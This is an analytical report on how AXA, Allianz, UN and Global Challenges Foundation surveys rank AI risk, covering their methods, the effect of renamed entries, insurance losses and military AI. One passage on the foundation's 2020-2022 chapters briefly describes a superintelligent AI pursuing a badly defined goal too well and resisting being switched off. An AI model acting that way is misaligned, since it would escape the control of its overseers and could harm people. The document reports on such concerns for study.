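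The 2026 result was a bigger change, and AXA calls it a historic shift, because climate change had led the experts' ranking in each of the five previous editions. AXA and Ipsos announced the ranking without scores or vote shares, so the announcement doesn't show how large AI's lead over climate change was. The share of experts who put climate change among their top five risks had already fallen from 63 per cent in 2024 to 55 per cent in 2025. AXA reported in 2025 that the risks in second, third and fourth place had all moved closer to climate change. Its summary names the fourth as social tensions, but its ranking puts AI fourth, so it isn't clear which of the two had gained.

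The shorter list of risks in AXA's 2026 survey could have helped AI. AXA cut the list from 25 risks to 20 while adding a new one, so six of the old entries must have been dropped or merged with others. The 2025 list had one entry for the ethics of technology, which experts in the Americas ranked 8th, and another for smart and autonomous systems. If AXA removed either entry, the people who used to choose it would most likely have turned to AI.

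The expert panel also grew by 750 people and five countries or regions. In 2025, AI ranked 5th among experts in Europe, 3rd in the Americas and Asia, and 2nd in Africa, where it was already ahead of climate change. Adding more experts from outside Europe would therefore have raised AI's global rank even if no one had become more worried about it.

Recruitment can't explain why the general public, a separate sample, also moved AI up five places in the same edition. The shorter list could have affected both groups, but six fewer entries seem unlikely to account for a rise from 7th to 2nd. Concern about AI most likely did grow between 2025 and 2026, though it is much less certain that it grew enough for AI to pass climate change on the old list of 25.

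### What AXA's respondents fear from AI

In 2025, AXA asked the people who had chosen AI to name their main concern about it. Among experts, 43 per cent picked "Emergence of advanced AI threatening human interests and violating human rights policies", as did half of the public. Of the experts, 24 per cent were most concerned that nobody can see how AI systems reach their results, 23 per cent chose the lack of uniform regulation, and 4 per cent chose the gap in investment between regions.

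The leading answer is hard to interpret because it combines two fears. People could choose it because they expect machines to escape human control or because they object to facial recognition at a railway station. It does show that these respondents were thinking about harm to people in general. In an interview in the same edition, AXA's chief data officer, Andreas Schertzinger, described a narrower set of dangers to companies, many of them insurable: AI that fails, discriminates or leaks data, and attacks on or through AI systems.

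In 2025, 11 per cent of the experts who chose AI thought the authorities were well prepared for it, the joint lowest figure for any risk. Ipsos' *AXA Future Risks Report 2026* (2026) puts the figure at 9 per cent a year later, and at 3 per cent in Europe. These figures are not necessarily a verdict on AI policy, because experts have little faith in the authorities on most subjects. In 2026, only 13 per cent thought them well prepared for climate change, which governments have been negotiating about for decades. The public is more confident, and in 2025 a third of those who chose AI thought the authorities were well prepared.

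The speed of AI seems to bother the experts more. In 2026, 54 per cent of those who chose AI as a risk called it rapidly emerging, rather than slowly emerging or already here. In 2025 the experts most often wanted stronger regulation, with sanctions for breaking the rules.

### The Allianz Risk Barometer

Allianz surveys people who buy, sell and assess commercial insurance, including underwriters and claims experts from its own companies. Each respondent picks an industry they know well and votes for up to three risks as the most important for it in the coming year. Allianz (2026) questioned 3,338 people in October and November 2025, and 44 per cent of them answered for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Since all three votes count equally, a risk that every respondent ranked third would come first.

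| Edition | Name of the entry, with the examples given to respondents | Rank | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | New technologies: AI, autonomous vehicles, 3D printing, Internet of Things, nanotechnology, blockchain | 9th | – |
| 2021 | New technologies | 11th | 9% |
| 2022 | New technologies: AI, connected and autonomous vehicles, electric and fuel cell vehicles, 3D printing, Internet of Things, nanotechnology, blockchain, 5G | 12th | 9% |
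| 2023 | New technologies: AI, connected and autonomous vehicles, electric vehicles, nanotechnology, blockchain, 5G | 14th | 6% |
| 2024 | New technologies: AI, connected and autonomous vehicles, lithium-ion batteries, electric vehicles, Metaverse | 12th | 9% |
| 2025 | New technologies: AI, connected and autonomous machines | 10th | 10% |
| 2026 | Artificial intelligence: implementation challenges, liability exposures, misinformation and disinformation | 2nd | 32% |

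For several years ChatGPT hardly affected the entry's results. Allianz (2023) published the lowest, 6 per cent, on 17 January 2023, and if the survey ran in autumn as usual, most or all respondents would have answered before ChatGPT's release. The low result may not mean that they had become less worried about technology. Energy crisis, a new entry that year, took 22 per cent, and worry about the economy more than doubled. Because respondents could name only three risks, they had fewer votes left for anything else.

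Allianz (2024) questioned its panel in October and November 2023, when ChatGPT had been public for almost a year and AXA's experts had already moved AI to 4th. Nine per cent named new technologies, the same share Allianz (2022) had reported two years earlier, when the examples included 3D printing.

The different time horizons probably account for most of this contrast. A risk manager in late 2023 could believe that AI would reshape society within ten years and still worry more about a ransomware attack or a flooded factory in the next twelve months. The World Economic Forum's respondents divided their answers in the same way that autumn. In the 2026 edition, Allianz's respondents appeared to stop making this distinction.

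### How much of the jump came from the new name

The entry was called "New technologies" in 2025 and "Artificial intelligence" in 2026, a change Allianz acknowledges in a methodology note to the 2026 edition. But the AI chapter of Allianz (2026) gives one unbroken ranking history under the new name, from 11th in 2021 to 2nd in 2026. Anyone who reads only that chapter will conclude that respondents ranked "artificial intelligence" 14th in 2023, when they were ranking a category that included electric cars and blockchain.

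The change of name could have raised or lowered the entry's share of votes. A narrower entry should lose the votes of people who were worried about some other technology, but respondents who had been recording AI worries under cyberattacks, regulation or reputation now had an obvious place to put them. The new entry is also broader than it seems, because its examples include misinformation, which the old entry never mentioned. A respondent skimming a list of twenty risks is more likely to stop at "Artificial intelligence" than at "New technologies", even when AI is the first example in the brackets.

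The published percentages add up to about 274 in both editions, so the average respondent named 2.7 risks each time. Since AI gained 22 points, the other risks combined must have lost about as many, and the table shows which ones lost the most. The 2025 figures are from Allianz (2025), which surveyed 3,778 people.

| Entry | 2025 | 2026 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| New technologies, then Artificial intelligence | 10% | 32% | +22 |
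| Cyber incidents | 38% | 42% | +4 |
| Changes in legislation and regulation | 25% | 26% | +1 |
| Shortage of skilled workforce, then Talent or labor issues | 9% | 8% | −1 |
| Business interruption | 31% | 29% | −2 |
| Theft, fraud, corruption | 7% | 5% | −2 |
| Energy crisis | 8% | 6% | −2 |
| Loss of reputation or brand value | 7% | 4% | −3 |
| Fire, explosion | 17% | 13% | −4 |
| Natural catastrophes | 29% | 21% | −8 |

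Judging by the changes in other entries, about a third of AI's gain appears to come from respondents moving existing worries about AI into the new entry. Reputation, fraud, business interruption and the workforce, where some of those worries would previously have been counted, lost 8 points between them. But cyber incidents, the most likely earlier category for such worries, gained 4 points, and legislation gained 1. The largest losses were in natural catastrophes and fire, which are unrelated to AI. Allianz attributes the fall in natural catastrophes to a quiet hurricane season.

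That estimate is rough because movements that cancel out don't appear in the totals. Some respondents may have switched from cyber incidents to AI while others, alarmed by the expensive attacks on British companies in 2025, switched to cyber incidents. The totals also don't show how many votes the more eye-catching name drew from people who would otherwise have chosen fire or floods. Allianz could have settled the matter by showing the old name to half of its respondents.

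The new name still seems unlikely to explain most of AI's rise. AI had been the first example in the old entry in every edition since at least 2022, so anyone seriously worried about it could have found it there. Even earlier, when Allianz (2020) asked which new technology had the greatest potential for future risk, the 1,718 people who answered put AI first. AI also rose from 13th to 8th on the World Economic Forum's current-year list over almost the same twelve months, although the name of its entry there did not change.

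Even if the new name accounted for half of the 22-point rise, AI would have had about 21 per cent, level with natural catastrophes in 5th place, and would still have been the biggest climber of the year. Only its second place, 3 points ahead of business interruption, depends on the name.

### What businesses mean by AI risk

Allianz's respondents are mostly concerned about things that could go wrong inside a company, which Allianz sorts into three groups. Operational risks include system failures and errors that spread through automated work. Legal risks include breaches of new regulations and liability when an AI system harms somebody. Reputational risks come from biased decisions, leaked data or false information. Allianz (2026) reports that respondents expect concerns about liability to intensify most. It isn't always clear who is responsible when a company uses another firm's model to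 make a decision that turns out to be discriminatory.

Allianz gives no percentages for these harms, so readers can't tell whether liability worries half of the respondents or only a few. The harms also resemble the examples printed next to the entry, which every respondent saw before voting, so a respondent who mentions misinformation after reading "misinformation / disinformation" on the form provides little independent evidence.

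AXA's respondents chose a danger to human interests and rights as their main concern, but Allianz asked about business risks over one year, which gave its respondents little opportunity to raise such a danger. Even job losses appear mainly as a matter of company policy. When asked how their companies were responding to automation, 49 per cent of Allianz's respondents mentioned retraining and 40 per cent mentioned replacing low-skilled roles with high-skilled ones. Only a third said their companies were setting up governance for ethical issues such as privacy and job displacement.

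Respondents were also rather positive about the technology. In the 2026 edition, 44 per cent thought AI was bringing their industry more benefits than risks, 19 per cent thought the opposite, 12 per cent thought it neither positive nor negative, and 25 per cent didn't know yet. A year earlier, Allianz (2025) had found that 50 per cent saw more benefits, 15 per cent more risks and 35 per cent neither.

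The change in answers may not mean that opinion had soured a little, because different kinds of people seem to have answered in the two years. Allianz apparently puts each of these extra questions only to the people who named the risk concerned. In the 2026 edition, 1,084 people answered the AI question, or 32.5 per cent of the panel, and 32 per cent of the panel had named AI as a top risk. The question on cyber security had 1,395 answers, or 41.8 per cent, and 42 per cent had named cyber incidents. The question on tariffs and supply chains had 970, or 29.1 per cent, and 29 per cent had named business interruption. The AI question may therefore not be a helpful check on the new name either, although it mentions AI in both years.

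In the 2025 edition, 1,450 people, or 38.4 per cent of the panel, answered the question about AI. That is far more than the 10 per cent who had named new technologies, but it matches the 38 per cent who had named cyber incidents. The 2025 answers therefore probably came from people worried about cyberattacks, and the 2026 answers from people worried about AI. If so, comparing the two editions cannot reliably show a change of opinion. The 2026 edition also seems to have added "don't know yet" as an option.

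In 2026, more than four in ten of the people who named AI as one of their three biggest risks also believed that it was doing their industry more good than harm. They seem to have ranked it highly because it matters a great deal and could go wrong, rather than because they would prefer to be without it. Daniel Muller, who follows emerging risks at Allianz, warned in the 2025 edition that companies that hesitate to adopt AI may fall behind their competitors.

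### Perceived risk and insured losses

Unlike the World Economic Forum, insurers have a record of what has gone wrong and what it cost. Allianz's article *AI Risk* compared the ranking with that record in July 2026, six months after AI reached second place. Clearly confirmed losses from AI remain few. Judged on claims alone, AI would not be among the main causes of loss, and Michael Daum, who leads Allianz's centre for AI claims, described the picture as "relatively calm".

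One explanation is that respondents ranked AI higher than the evidence supports. This would be unusual, because most of the big swings in the Risk Barometer have followed visible damage. Pandemics had 40 per cent of the vote in the 2021 edition, 22 per cent in 2022 and 7 per cent in 2023. The energy crisis fell from 22 per cent in 2023 to 6 per cent in 2026. Cyber incidents took a decade to climb from 8th to 1st, and their costs are now clear. The attack that halted production at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover in 2025 may have cost £2.1 billion. AI rose from 10th to 2nd in one year without any comparable loss, and respondents had been reading about it almost daily.

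Allianz prefers another explanation, that the claims will come later. Daum and his colleagues argue that losses usually lag behind the adoption of a technology and can then grow quickly. Most companies were still running pilot projects when they answered the 2026 survey, so little AI was in use that could fail. The article also stresses that AI systems make errors even when they are properly designed and installed. A program that wrongly rejects one application in a thousand does little harm in a trial with 500 applicants, but with two million applicants it would produce about 2,000 wrongful rejections with the same cause, which might all be part of one lawsuit.

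Allianz adds that there is a large "grey area" of losses in which AI probably played a part but nobody can prove it. Criminals may have used AI to write a convincing email or imitate an executive's voice, and the insurer will record the loss as fraud or a cyberattack. This is a good reason to think that the count of AI losses is too low, but a weaker reason to expect a wave of new ones, because insurers have already paid these claims under another heading. It also casts some doubt on ranking AI as a separate risk. If AI mostly makes existing crimes more effective, respondents who named cyber incidents had already covered much of the danger.

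Allianz also has an interest in this argument, since it sells cover against the losses it expects. That doesn't make the argument wrong, and the company could have chosen not to disclose that claims have been calm so far. But an expectation of losses at an unspecified date is hard to test.

Insurance claims are an incomplete measure of the losses AI causes. A company that spends heavily on an AI system that never works has lost money, and so has one whose customers leave after a chatbot embarrasses it, but neither would normally have a policy that pays out. *AI tops AXA's risk ranking* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that the insurance broker WTW finds clients questioning whether their existing policies cover losses from generative AI. Respondents to the Risk Barometer name the risks that matter most to a business, insured or not, so they could be right about AI even if insurers receive few AI claims.

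The first explanation looks stronger for the single year that the question covers. Halfway through that year, in July 2026, Allianz had not found confirmed losses on anything like the scale that second place would suggest. The second explanation is plausible over a longer period, and the types of claim will be a better guide than the total, because cyber and fraud claims will always be hard to attribute to AI. Claims against directors are easier to attribute, and Allianz already sees some over "AI washing", in which a company exaggerates what its AI can do. Disputes over the material used to train language models are also becoming more prominent. If losses do lag behind adoption, the clearest sign will be a rise in these cases and in liability claims over automated decisions, where the claimant has to name the AI system as the cause.

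## The United Nations Global Risk Report

The United Nations has published its Global Risk Report twice, using surveys from 2024 and 2026. Respondents judge how serious each risk is and how well the UN and other multilateral institutions could deal with it. In 2024 they ranked AI 17th of 28 risks by importance. The UN says concern about AI then rose sharply. AI's ranking for preparedness fell from 21st in 2024 to 24th in 2026.

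### Why the UN began its own survey

Secretary-General António Guterres proposed the report in 2021 in *Our Common Agenda*, his plan for stronger international cooperation. In its questionnaire, the United Nations (2024) said that recent global shocks had shown that the multilateral system needed to manage risks better. The UN planned to publish the results before September 2024, when world leaders were due to meet at the Summit of the Future.

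The UN missed that date. Respondents answered between February and May 2024, but the report came out only around the start of July 2025, when the answers were about thirteen months old, according to the International Environment Forum's *UN Global Risk Report 2024* (2025). In the preface, Guterres acknowledged that circumstances had since changed. That was certainly true of AI, since OpenAI had released its first reasoning model after the survey closed.

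The UN had promised a second report by December 2026 and released it early, on 15 September. The survey ran from 19 February to 24 April, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN survey shows rising fears of major war* (2026), so the delay between the survey's close and the report's release fell to under five months.

### What respondents rate

The UN drew an initial list of over 100 risks from more than 40 existing risk reports. Researchers at the University of Denver estimated how likely each was by 2050 and how much harm it could do, and more than 20 specialists from UN bodies reviewed the shortlist. By February 2024 they had settled on 28 risks in five groups: political, technological, economic, environmental and societal. This was more than a year after ChatGPT's release, so the list included AI from the start, but the series has no earlier edition to compare it with.

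Respondents rated every risk from 1 to 7 for its likelihood by 2050 and for its severity if it happened. These two ratings make up the importance score. Respondents also said how soon they expected each risk to do significant harm to a large portion of humanity.

The UN asked each person about preparedness for only five of the 28 risks, chosen at random. It kept 1,111 responses in 2024, so at most about 200 people rated the world's readiness for AI (1,111 × 5 ÷ 28 ≈ 198). For the same five risks, respondents chose the most helpful kinds of action, such as joint action by several governments, and the main barriers, such as weak coordination or lack of money.

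The UN sought respondents with professional experience of risk but told them they needed no specialised knowledge of any particular risk. In 2024, 39 per cent of respondents were risk experts or academics, 35 per cent worked for civil society groups, and under 10 per cent came from business. In the World Economic Forum's survey, by contrast, executives are the largest group.

The full name of the AI entry is "Negative Outcomes of AI and Frontier Technologies". The United Nations defines it as the intentional or unintentional harm to societies and ecosystems from progress in AI and related technologies, and gives inequality, bias, conflict and misinformation as examples. Inequality, war and misinformation also have their own entries, which all ranked in the top ten in 2024. The definition doesn't mention humans losing control of AI.

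Unlike the Forum, the UN has kept a separate entry in both editions for "Technology-Driven Power Concentration", which covers the influence and resources that private companies and others can accumulate through technology.

### AI and power concentration in the two editions

| Measure | AI and frontier technologies, 2024 | AI and frontier technologies, 2026 | Power concentration, 2024 | Power concentration, 2026 |
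|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance | 17th of 28 (score 31.0) | Rose sharply | 19th of 28 (score 30.8) | Rose sharply |
| Expected timing | 42% expected it between 2025 and 2031, the highest share for any risk | Not among the reported big movers | Outside the top five for every period | Not among the reported big movers |
| Preparedness (28th is the worst) | 21st (4.1 out of 7) | 24th | 23rd (4.1 out of 7) | 22nd |

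In its summary of the 2026 findings, the United Nations does not quantify the "sharp" rise. The 2024 scores were close enough that a small increase would have moved AI a long way up the list. The scores appear to be the product of the likelihood and severity ratings, which would make the maximum 49. The twelve risks ranked 10th to 21st were within 2.4 points of one another, and AI was 1.6 points behind large-scale war, which ranked 10th. If the other scores had stayed the same, raising AI's likelihood and severity ratings by about 0.15 points each would have put it in the top ten.

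AI may also have risen in the ranking because other risks fell. Biorisks (disease outbreaks of any origin) and new pandemics ranked 11th and 12th in 2024, not far above AI, and then fell in importance more than any other risk. If both dropped below AI, it would have climbed two places even if its score had not changed.

The regional results suggest that this explanation is incomplete. In 2024, AI was in the top ten only in Eastern and South-Eastern Asia and in North Africa and Western Asia, which together supplied 161 respondents. By 2026, AI-related risks had entered the top ten in Europe and North America, according to allAfrica's *World Fears Major War More Than Any Other Global Risk* (2026), a text from the UN's news service. Europe and North America supplied 46 per cent of respondents in 2024, so a change of opinion there would strongly affect the world average.

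The list of risks seems to have stayed the same. Both editions cover 28 risks in five groups and use the same names for the AI and power concentration entries, so a new label can't explain the rise, though it might in the Allianz survey. But the panel grew from 1,111 people in 136 countries to 1,300 in 155. A different mix of regions could raise AI's place in the world ranking but not its place within Europe and North America, although a different mix of professions within that region could.

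In 2024, 42 per cent of respondents expected trouble from AI between 2025 and 2031, making it the leading risk for those years, ahead of a new pandemic at 41 per cent. This lead is a little less striking than it looks because respondents could choose only one period per risk. Misinformation, for example, could hardly lead for 2025 to 2031 when 84 per cent thought it was already happening. Still, the result fits the World Economic Forum panel's rankings, which place AI far higher over ten years than over two.

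### Preparedness

Respondents to the 2024 survey rated preparedness by separately scoring multilateral institutions' ability to identify a risk before it becomes a significant threat, reduce its likelihood, and limit the damage if it happens.

| Risk, 2024 edition | Identify | Reduce | Limit damage | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change inaction | 5.5 | 4.6 | 4.4 | 4.8 |
| All 28 risks | 4.7 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 4.3 |
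| AI and frontier technologies | 4.2 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Technology-driven power concentration | 4.4 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| Cybersecurity breakdown | 4.1 | 3.7 | 3.9 | 3.9 |

AI ranked low almost entirely because of its rating for identification, meaning how well institutions could see the risk coming. That rating was half a point below the average for all risks, and only space-based events, cybersecurity breakdowns and geoengineering disasters scored lower. Respondents thought institutions were about as able to reduce the likelihood of harm from AI, and to limit the damage, as they were for the average risk.

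Over the next two years governments tried to fix this problem, and by the time the UN's second survey opened they had two editions of the *International AI Safety Report* to consult. AI still fell three places in the ranking for overall preparedness, to 24th. Respondents may have thought the technology was moving faster than institutions were learning about it.

A fall of three places could also be noise. In 2024, fifteen of the 28 risks had average preparedness scores between 3.9 and 4.3. If individual ratings typically differed from the average by 1.5 points, an average of about 200 ratings would have a margin of error of about 0.2 points either way, enough to move AI several places up or down. Power concentration's move from 23rd to 22nd is too small to be meaningful.

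The low ranking of technological risks as a group is more reliable. All four were in the bottom eight in 2024 and in the bottom seven in 2026, when cybersecurity breakdown came 26th and geoengineering disasters 27th, according to Xinhua. AXA's experts rate the authorities' readiness for AI equally poorly, although AXA doesn't ask specifically about international bodies.

### Global vulnerabilities

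The UN uses the term "global vulnerabilities" for risks that respondents consider both important and poorly prepared for. In the 2024 edition, it plotted every risk by its importance and preparedness scores and identified eleven vulnerabilities. Misinformation was the clearest case. The others fell into three groups, which were environmental risks, societal risks including pandemics, and technological risks consisting of cybersecurity breakdown, AI and power concentration.

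AI qualified more because of poor preparedness than because of importance. The UN describes all eleven as "very important", but AI and power concentration were in the lower half of the importance ranking. The UN also does not seem to have applied the two scores strictly. It left out the spread of non-state actors, such as terrorist and criminal groups, which had the same rounded importance score as power concentration (30.8) and a worse preparedness score (3.9 against 4.1).

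By the same test, AI has a stronger claim in 2026, because respondents consider it more important and rank the world's preparedness for it lower than in 2024. Power concentration also qualifies more easily, since its importance has risen and its preparedness ranking is about the same.

The 2024 edition gave AI little attention, even though it was on the list. The UN illustrated the vulnerabilities with four scenarios of the world up to 2050, built around a natural disaster, a disinformation campaign, a pandemic and a cyberattack. AI is mainly a useful tool in these scenarios, for example helping rich countries monitor the environment and protect their people, and the danger is mostly that poorer countries lack it. Guterres promised a task team on misinformation and new procedures for global shocks, but nothing specifically on AI.

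### How far a war can move a ranking

Xinhua's list of the risks that moved most between the two editions does not include AI. Large-scale war rose 16 places in the ranking by imminence, and global financial crisis and supply chain collapse rose 12 each. Biodiversity decline fell 17 places, large-scale pollution 10, and biorisks and shortages of natural resources 8 each. The eight risks on the list gained a net four places. Gains and losses in rank cancel out, so the other 20 risks, including AI, must have lost a net four.

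Part of this movement may come from how the UN asked about timing. In 2024 the earliest answer respondents could choose was "currently occurring", which suits a slow process such as species loss. The UN reports the 2026 results as the share of respondents who expect a risk within one year, or within seven. If it also changed the answer options, sudden events would have looked more imminent and gradual ones less so. The results fit that pattern, since war, a financial crash, supply chain collapse and a cyber breakdown all went up, while species loss, pollution and shortages all went down.

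But a change of wording can't fully explain war's rise in the rankings. allAfrica reports that war and geopolitical tension were among the top five risks in one region in 2024 and in six of the seven regions in 2026. War was also the only risk in the top six on all four of the UN's main measures, which are importance, imminence, connection to other risks and lack of preparedness. Respondents had evidently become much more afraid of war, and 36 per cent of them expected it to affect a significant share of humanity within a year.

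Pandemics, by contrast, fell in the ranking. In 2024 they were in the top ten in three regions, including Sub-Saharan Africa, and two years later they were in none. Little seems to have happened between the two surveys to make a pandemic much less dangerous, so the simplest explanation is that Covid-19 had receded further into the past. The Global Risk Report similarly warns that environmental risks have become less visible rather than less dangerous. It adds that problems that attract less attention often lose funding as well, so a fall in the ranking can itself do harm.

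If memories of one crisis can fade and fear of another can grow this quickly, some of the concern about AI may also depend on how much people have been hearing about it. Unlike war and pandemics, however, AI gained importance without a single disaster to explain it, much as it did in the Allianz survey. Respondents may have been reacting to the technology's steady progress and spread, or simply to the coverage, and the UN's averages don't show which.

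### What two editions can show about a trend

Two surveys can show that opinion differed between spring 2024 and spring 2026, but not whether concern about AI rose steadily, jumped in a single month or had already peaked before the second survey opened. They also can't show how much the results would vary between two surveys if nothing had changed, which readers would need to know before treating a three-place move as meaningful. The regional rankings are even less reliable, because in 2024 only 27 people represented all of Oceania.

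The UN series can't measure the effect of ChatGPT's release either, since the UN had no survey before late 2022. It does show that worry about AI kept growing well after the initial shock. The name of the AI entry stayed the same throughout, and most respondents don't work in business or insurance. The Forum's ten-year ranking of AI shows little of that growth, as it barely moved between the 2024 and 2026 editions.

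A third survey would help a good deal if the UN keeps the same questions and publishes the scores alongside the ranks. If the UN keeps surveying every two years, respondents will next answer in spring 2028, and AI developments since 24 April 2026 cannot affect its rankings before then.

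## The Global Challenges Foundation reports and the Doomsday Clock

The Global Challenges Foundation and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists do not rank risks, so readers have to compare their texts to see how each institution's view of AI has changed. From 2020 to 2022 the foundation published a chapter on AI in which the worst case was human extinction. Its 2024 edition had no AI chapter, and its 2026 edition has one on AI in military decision-making. The Bulletin's Doomsday Clock moved from 100 seconds to midnight in 2020 to 85 in 2026, mostly for reasons other than AI.

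### How the foundation makes its report

László Szombatfalvy, a Swedish financial analyst, founded the Global Challenges Foundation in 2012. The foundation's *Launching soon* (2022), a notice for that year's report, defines a global catastrophic risk as a catastrophe that would kill more than ten per cent of humanity or do damage on a similar scale.

For the 2020, 2021 and 2022 editions, a small team covered the same ten risks in a standard format, and an outside expert reviewed each chapter. The team presented the report as a complement to the Forum's, which records what political and economic leaders perceive, while the foundation's was meant to examine the risks themselves. The report grouped the ten into current risks from human action, natural catastrophes and emerging risks, and gave AI as its example of an emerging risk.

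The foundation switched to signed essays in 2024 and kept signed articles in its 2026 edition, so much of what a chapter covers now depends on who writes it.

### One AI chapter in three editions

The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2020* has a five-page chapter on AI, reviewed by Ariel Conn, who runs the consultancy Magnitude 10. The chapter concerns AI that becomes significantly smarter than any person. It describes two routes to disaster as more likely than a machine turning psychopathic. People might deliberately misuse a powerful system, or the system might be far too good at a task that its makers had defined badly. Social media recommendation algorithms had already shown both problems on a small scale by helping to spread false news.

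The chapter also gave a forecast from a survey, in which the median expert saw a 50 per cent chance that AI would be able to do most tasks as well as a human by 2050. Once such AI existed, the forecast gave superintelligence at least a 5 per cent chance of following within two years and a 50 per cent chance within thirty.

Conn reported that researchers had counted 84 documents setting out ethical principles for AI, 88 per cent of them released after 2016, but that companies and countries still faced minimal oversight.

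The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2021* (2021) reprinted most of this chapter and added a box on why nobody could simply switch off a misbehaving AI. Social media companies could not turn off false news without losing the real news that the same algorithms spread, and turning off an advanced AI might one day be like turning off the internet. Conn also reviewed AI's poor performance against Covid-19. One study of more than 300 papers on detecting the disease in chest X-rays found that none of the methods was good enough for clinical use. She now called the reliance on voluntary principles "woefully insufficient".

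The Global Challenges Foundation's announcement page, *The Global Catastrophic Risks Report 2022* (2022), gives the 2022 edition's release date as 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT. The chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2022* (2022) was as current as a printed report could reasonably be. It covered GPT-3 (the language model that preceded ChatGPT), the image generator DALL-E 2, and Gato, a DeepMind system that could perform over 600 tasks. Conn left open whether Gato was a step towards general intelligence.

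That edition was also the first to discuss binding rules in detail. The European Commission had proposed an AI Act with four levels of risk, from uses it would ban to uses it would barely regulate, and fines of up to €30 million or 6 per cent of a company's revenue. The chapter used chatbots as its example of the "low" level, where the main duty was to tell users they were dealing with a machine. It described the proposal accurately, but the timing was unlucky because concern about chatbots grew after ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

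The foundation seems to have reissued its account of AI every year without reassessing it each time. All three editions give the same forecast, including the percentages, and the same paragraph explaining why AI belongs among the emerging risks. The 2020 notes for that introduction cite web pages that the team had last viewed in April 2017. The foundation added new boxes and mentions of new laws to an argument that was several years old. The argument was not wrong, and parts of it have held up well. In *Artificial intelligence*, the summary on the foundation's website, Conn (2022) warned that capabilities might evolve extremely quickly if AI development became automated. But a reader who assumed that the judgement dated from the year on the cover would have been misled.

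| Edition | Published | AI chapter | Worst case | Main remedy | Pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2020 | AI in general, reviewed by Ariel Conn | Human extinction | Voluntary principles, with legislation at an early stage | 5 |
| 2021 | 2021 | The same, reviewed by Conn | Human extinction | Voluntary principles, now judged inadequate | 6 |
| 2022 | 30 November 2022 | The same, reviewed by Conn | Human extinction | Binding law, led by the EU | 7 |
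| 2024 | January 2024 | None | – | Some UN proposals, in an essay on weapons | – |
| 2026 | 15 December 2025 | AI in military decision-making, by Denise Garcia | Loss of control over a war, possibly a nuclear one | Confidence-building, transparency and legal accountability between states | 9, with references |

### The edition without AI

In October 2022 the Global Challenges Foundation still called its report annual, but it published no 2023 edition. The next edition, *Global Catastrophic Risks 2024* (2024), appeared about fourteen months after ChatGPT's release. It was written during 2023, when AI was usually in the news, but it is the only one of the five editions with no chapter on AI.

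The foundation explained briefly that it had chosen to focus on "three of the most significant threats of today", which were climate change, ecological collapse and weapons of mass destruction. AI lost its chapter along with pandemics, asteroids and supervolcanoes. Dropping pandemics so soon after Covid-19 suggests that the editors were simplifying the report around dangers they thought reinforced one another, rather than judging that the other risks had shrunk.

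AI still came up in the essays. Joyeeta Gupta, who studies environmental governance, mentioned it as one of the technological risks that keep lawmakers permanently behind events. Richard Gowen of the International Crisis Group, which works to prevent wars, discussed it at more length in his essay on UN Secretary-General António Guterres's *New Agenda for Peace*. Guterres had proposed a legally binding ban on autonomous weapons that operate without human control, and a new institution, possibly modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to reduce the dangers of AI to peace and security. Gowen pointed out that Guterres had not repeated technology leaders' warnings that AI might threaten humanity's existence. Gowen thought governments were unlikely to agree on binding rules quickly.

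Gowen's essay already covers the subject of the 2026 chapter and frames it the same way. The 2024 edition put AI under weapons of mass destruction and treated it as a matter for diplomats.

### AI returns as a military problem

For the 2026 edition, the foundation commissioned Denise Garcia, a political scientist who sits on the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military. Her *AI in military decision-making* (Garcia, 2025) focuses mostly on decision support systems, software that analyses intelligence and recommends actions to commanders. Several armed forces already use these systems.

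The danger builds gradually. An army adopts the software because it shortens the time between seeing something and acting on it, and rival armies follow for fear of being slower. Commanders then have less time to question a recommendation and become more likely to accept it. Yet machine-learning systems can behave unpredictably when circumstances differ from their training data, as they will in most new wars, and an enemy can deliberately feed them false data. Governments could start an escalation and then be unable to stop it.

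Garcia considers nuclear command and control the most serious long-term case. AI in early-warning systems could produce more false alarms and would give hackers new ways to break in. She also shares the World Economic Forum's worry that governments might lose confidence in their ability to strike back after a first attack.

Supporters of military AI answer that better information could reduce casualties and make targeting more accurate. Garcia accepts that faster responses and fewer casualties are real benefits, but doubts that international law can survive the use of military AI. The laws of war require someone to judge whether a target is military and whether the expected harm to civilians is proportionate. If a commander has a few seconds to approve the output of a system that nobody can fully explain, it is hard to say who made those judgements.

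The 2026 edition includes differing views on how much AI in nuclear command matters. Wilfred Wan of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, who wrote its article on weapons of mass destruction, argues that diplomats have focused too narrowly on the issue. He is more worried that conventional and nuclear missions are becoming entangled. In June 2025 Ukraine damaged more than 40 Russian strategic bombers with drones that AI had probably helped to train. Russia relies on such bombers for part of its nuclear force, so it could have interpreted a conventional attack as an attempt to disarm it, even though the attack did not involve AI in nuclear command. If Wan is right, a promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear launches would leave much of the danger in place.

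Garcia describes three sets of talks on military AI. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva since 2017, but those talks require consensus and have stalled over definitions. Smaller countries and middle powers have led summits on responsible military AI, but the summits' principles are voluntary. The UN General Assembly has passed resolutions by large majorities, including one in November 2024 by 165 votes to two. Moving the treaty talks to the Assembly would end the need for consensus, but the major military powers might then ignore the result. She wants countries to share more information about their systems, agree on who is legally responsible for them and build in safeguards from the design stage.

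The earlier chapters also discussed weapons, but they treated war as one of the ways the world might end up with an AI that nobody controlled. In 2020, 2021 and 2022, Conn worried that a race for autonomous weapons could turn into a race for advanced AI in general, and that developers in a hurry would get careless. Garcia's chapter in the 2026 edition is entirely about war and does not discuss machines smarter than people, extinction or the misuse of AI by terrorists.

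### Lag or a defensible choice

The foundation narrowed its treatment of AI by dropping the general chapter in 2024 and commissioning one on military AI for 2026. The foreword to the 2026 edition does not explain the narrower scope, but it shows the foundation's thinking by calling a binding agreement on autonomous weapons urgent and mentioning military AI in the same sentence as weapons of mass destruction.

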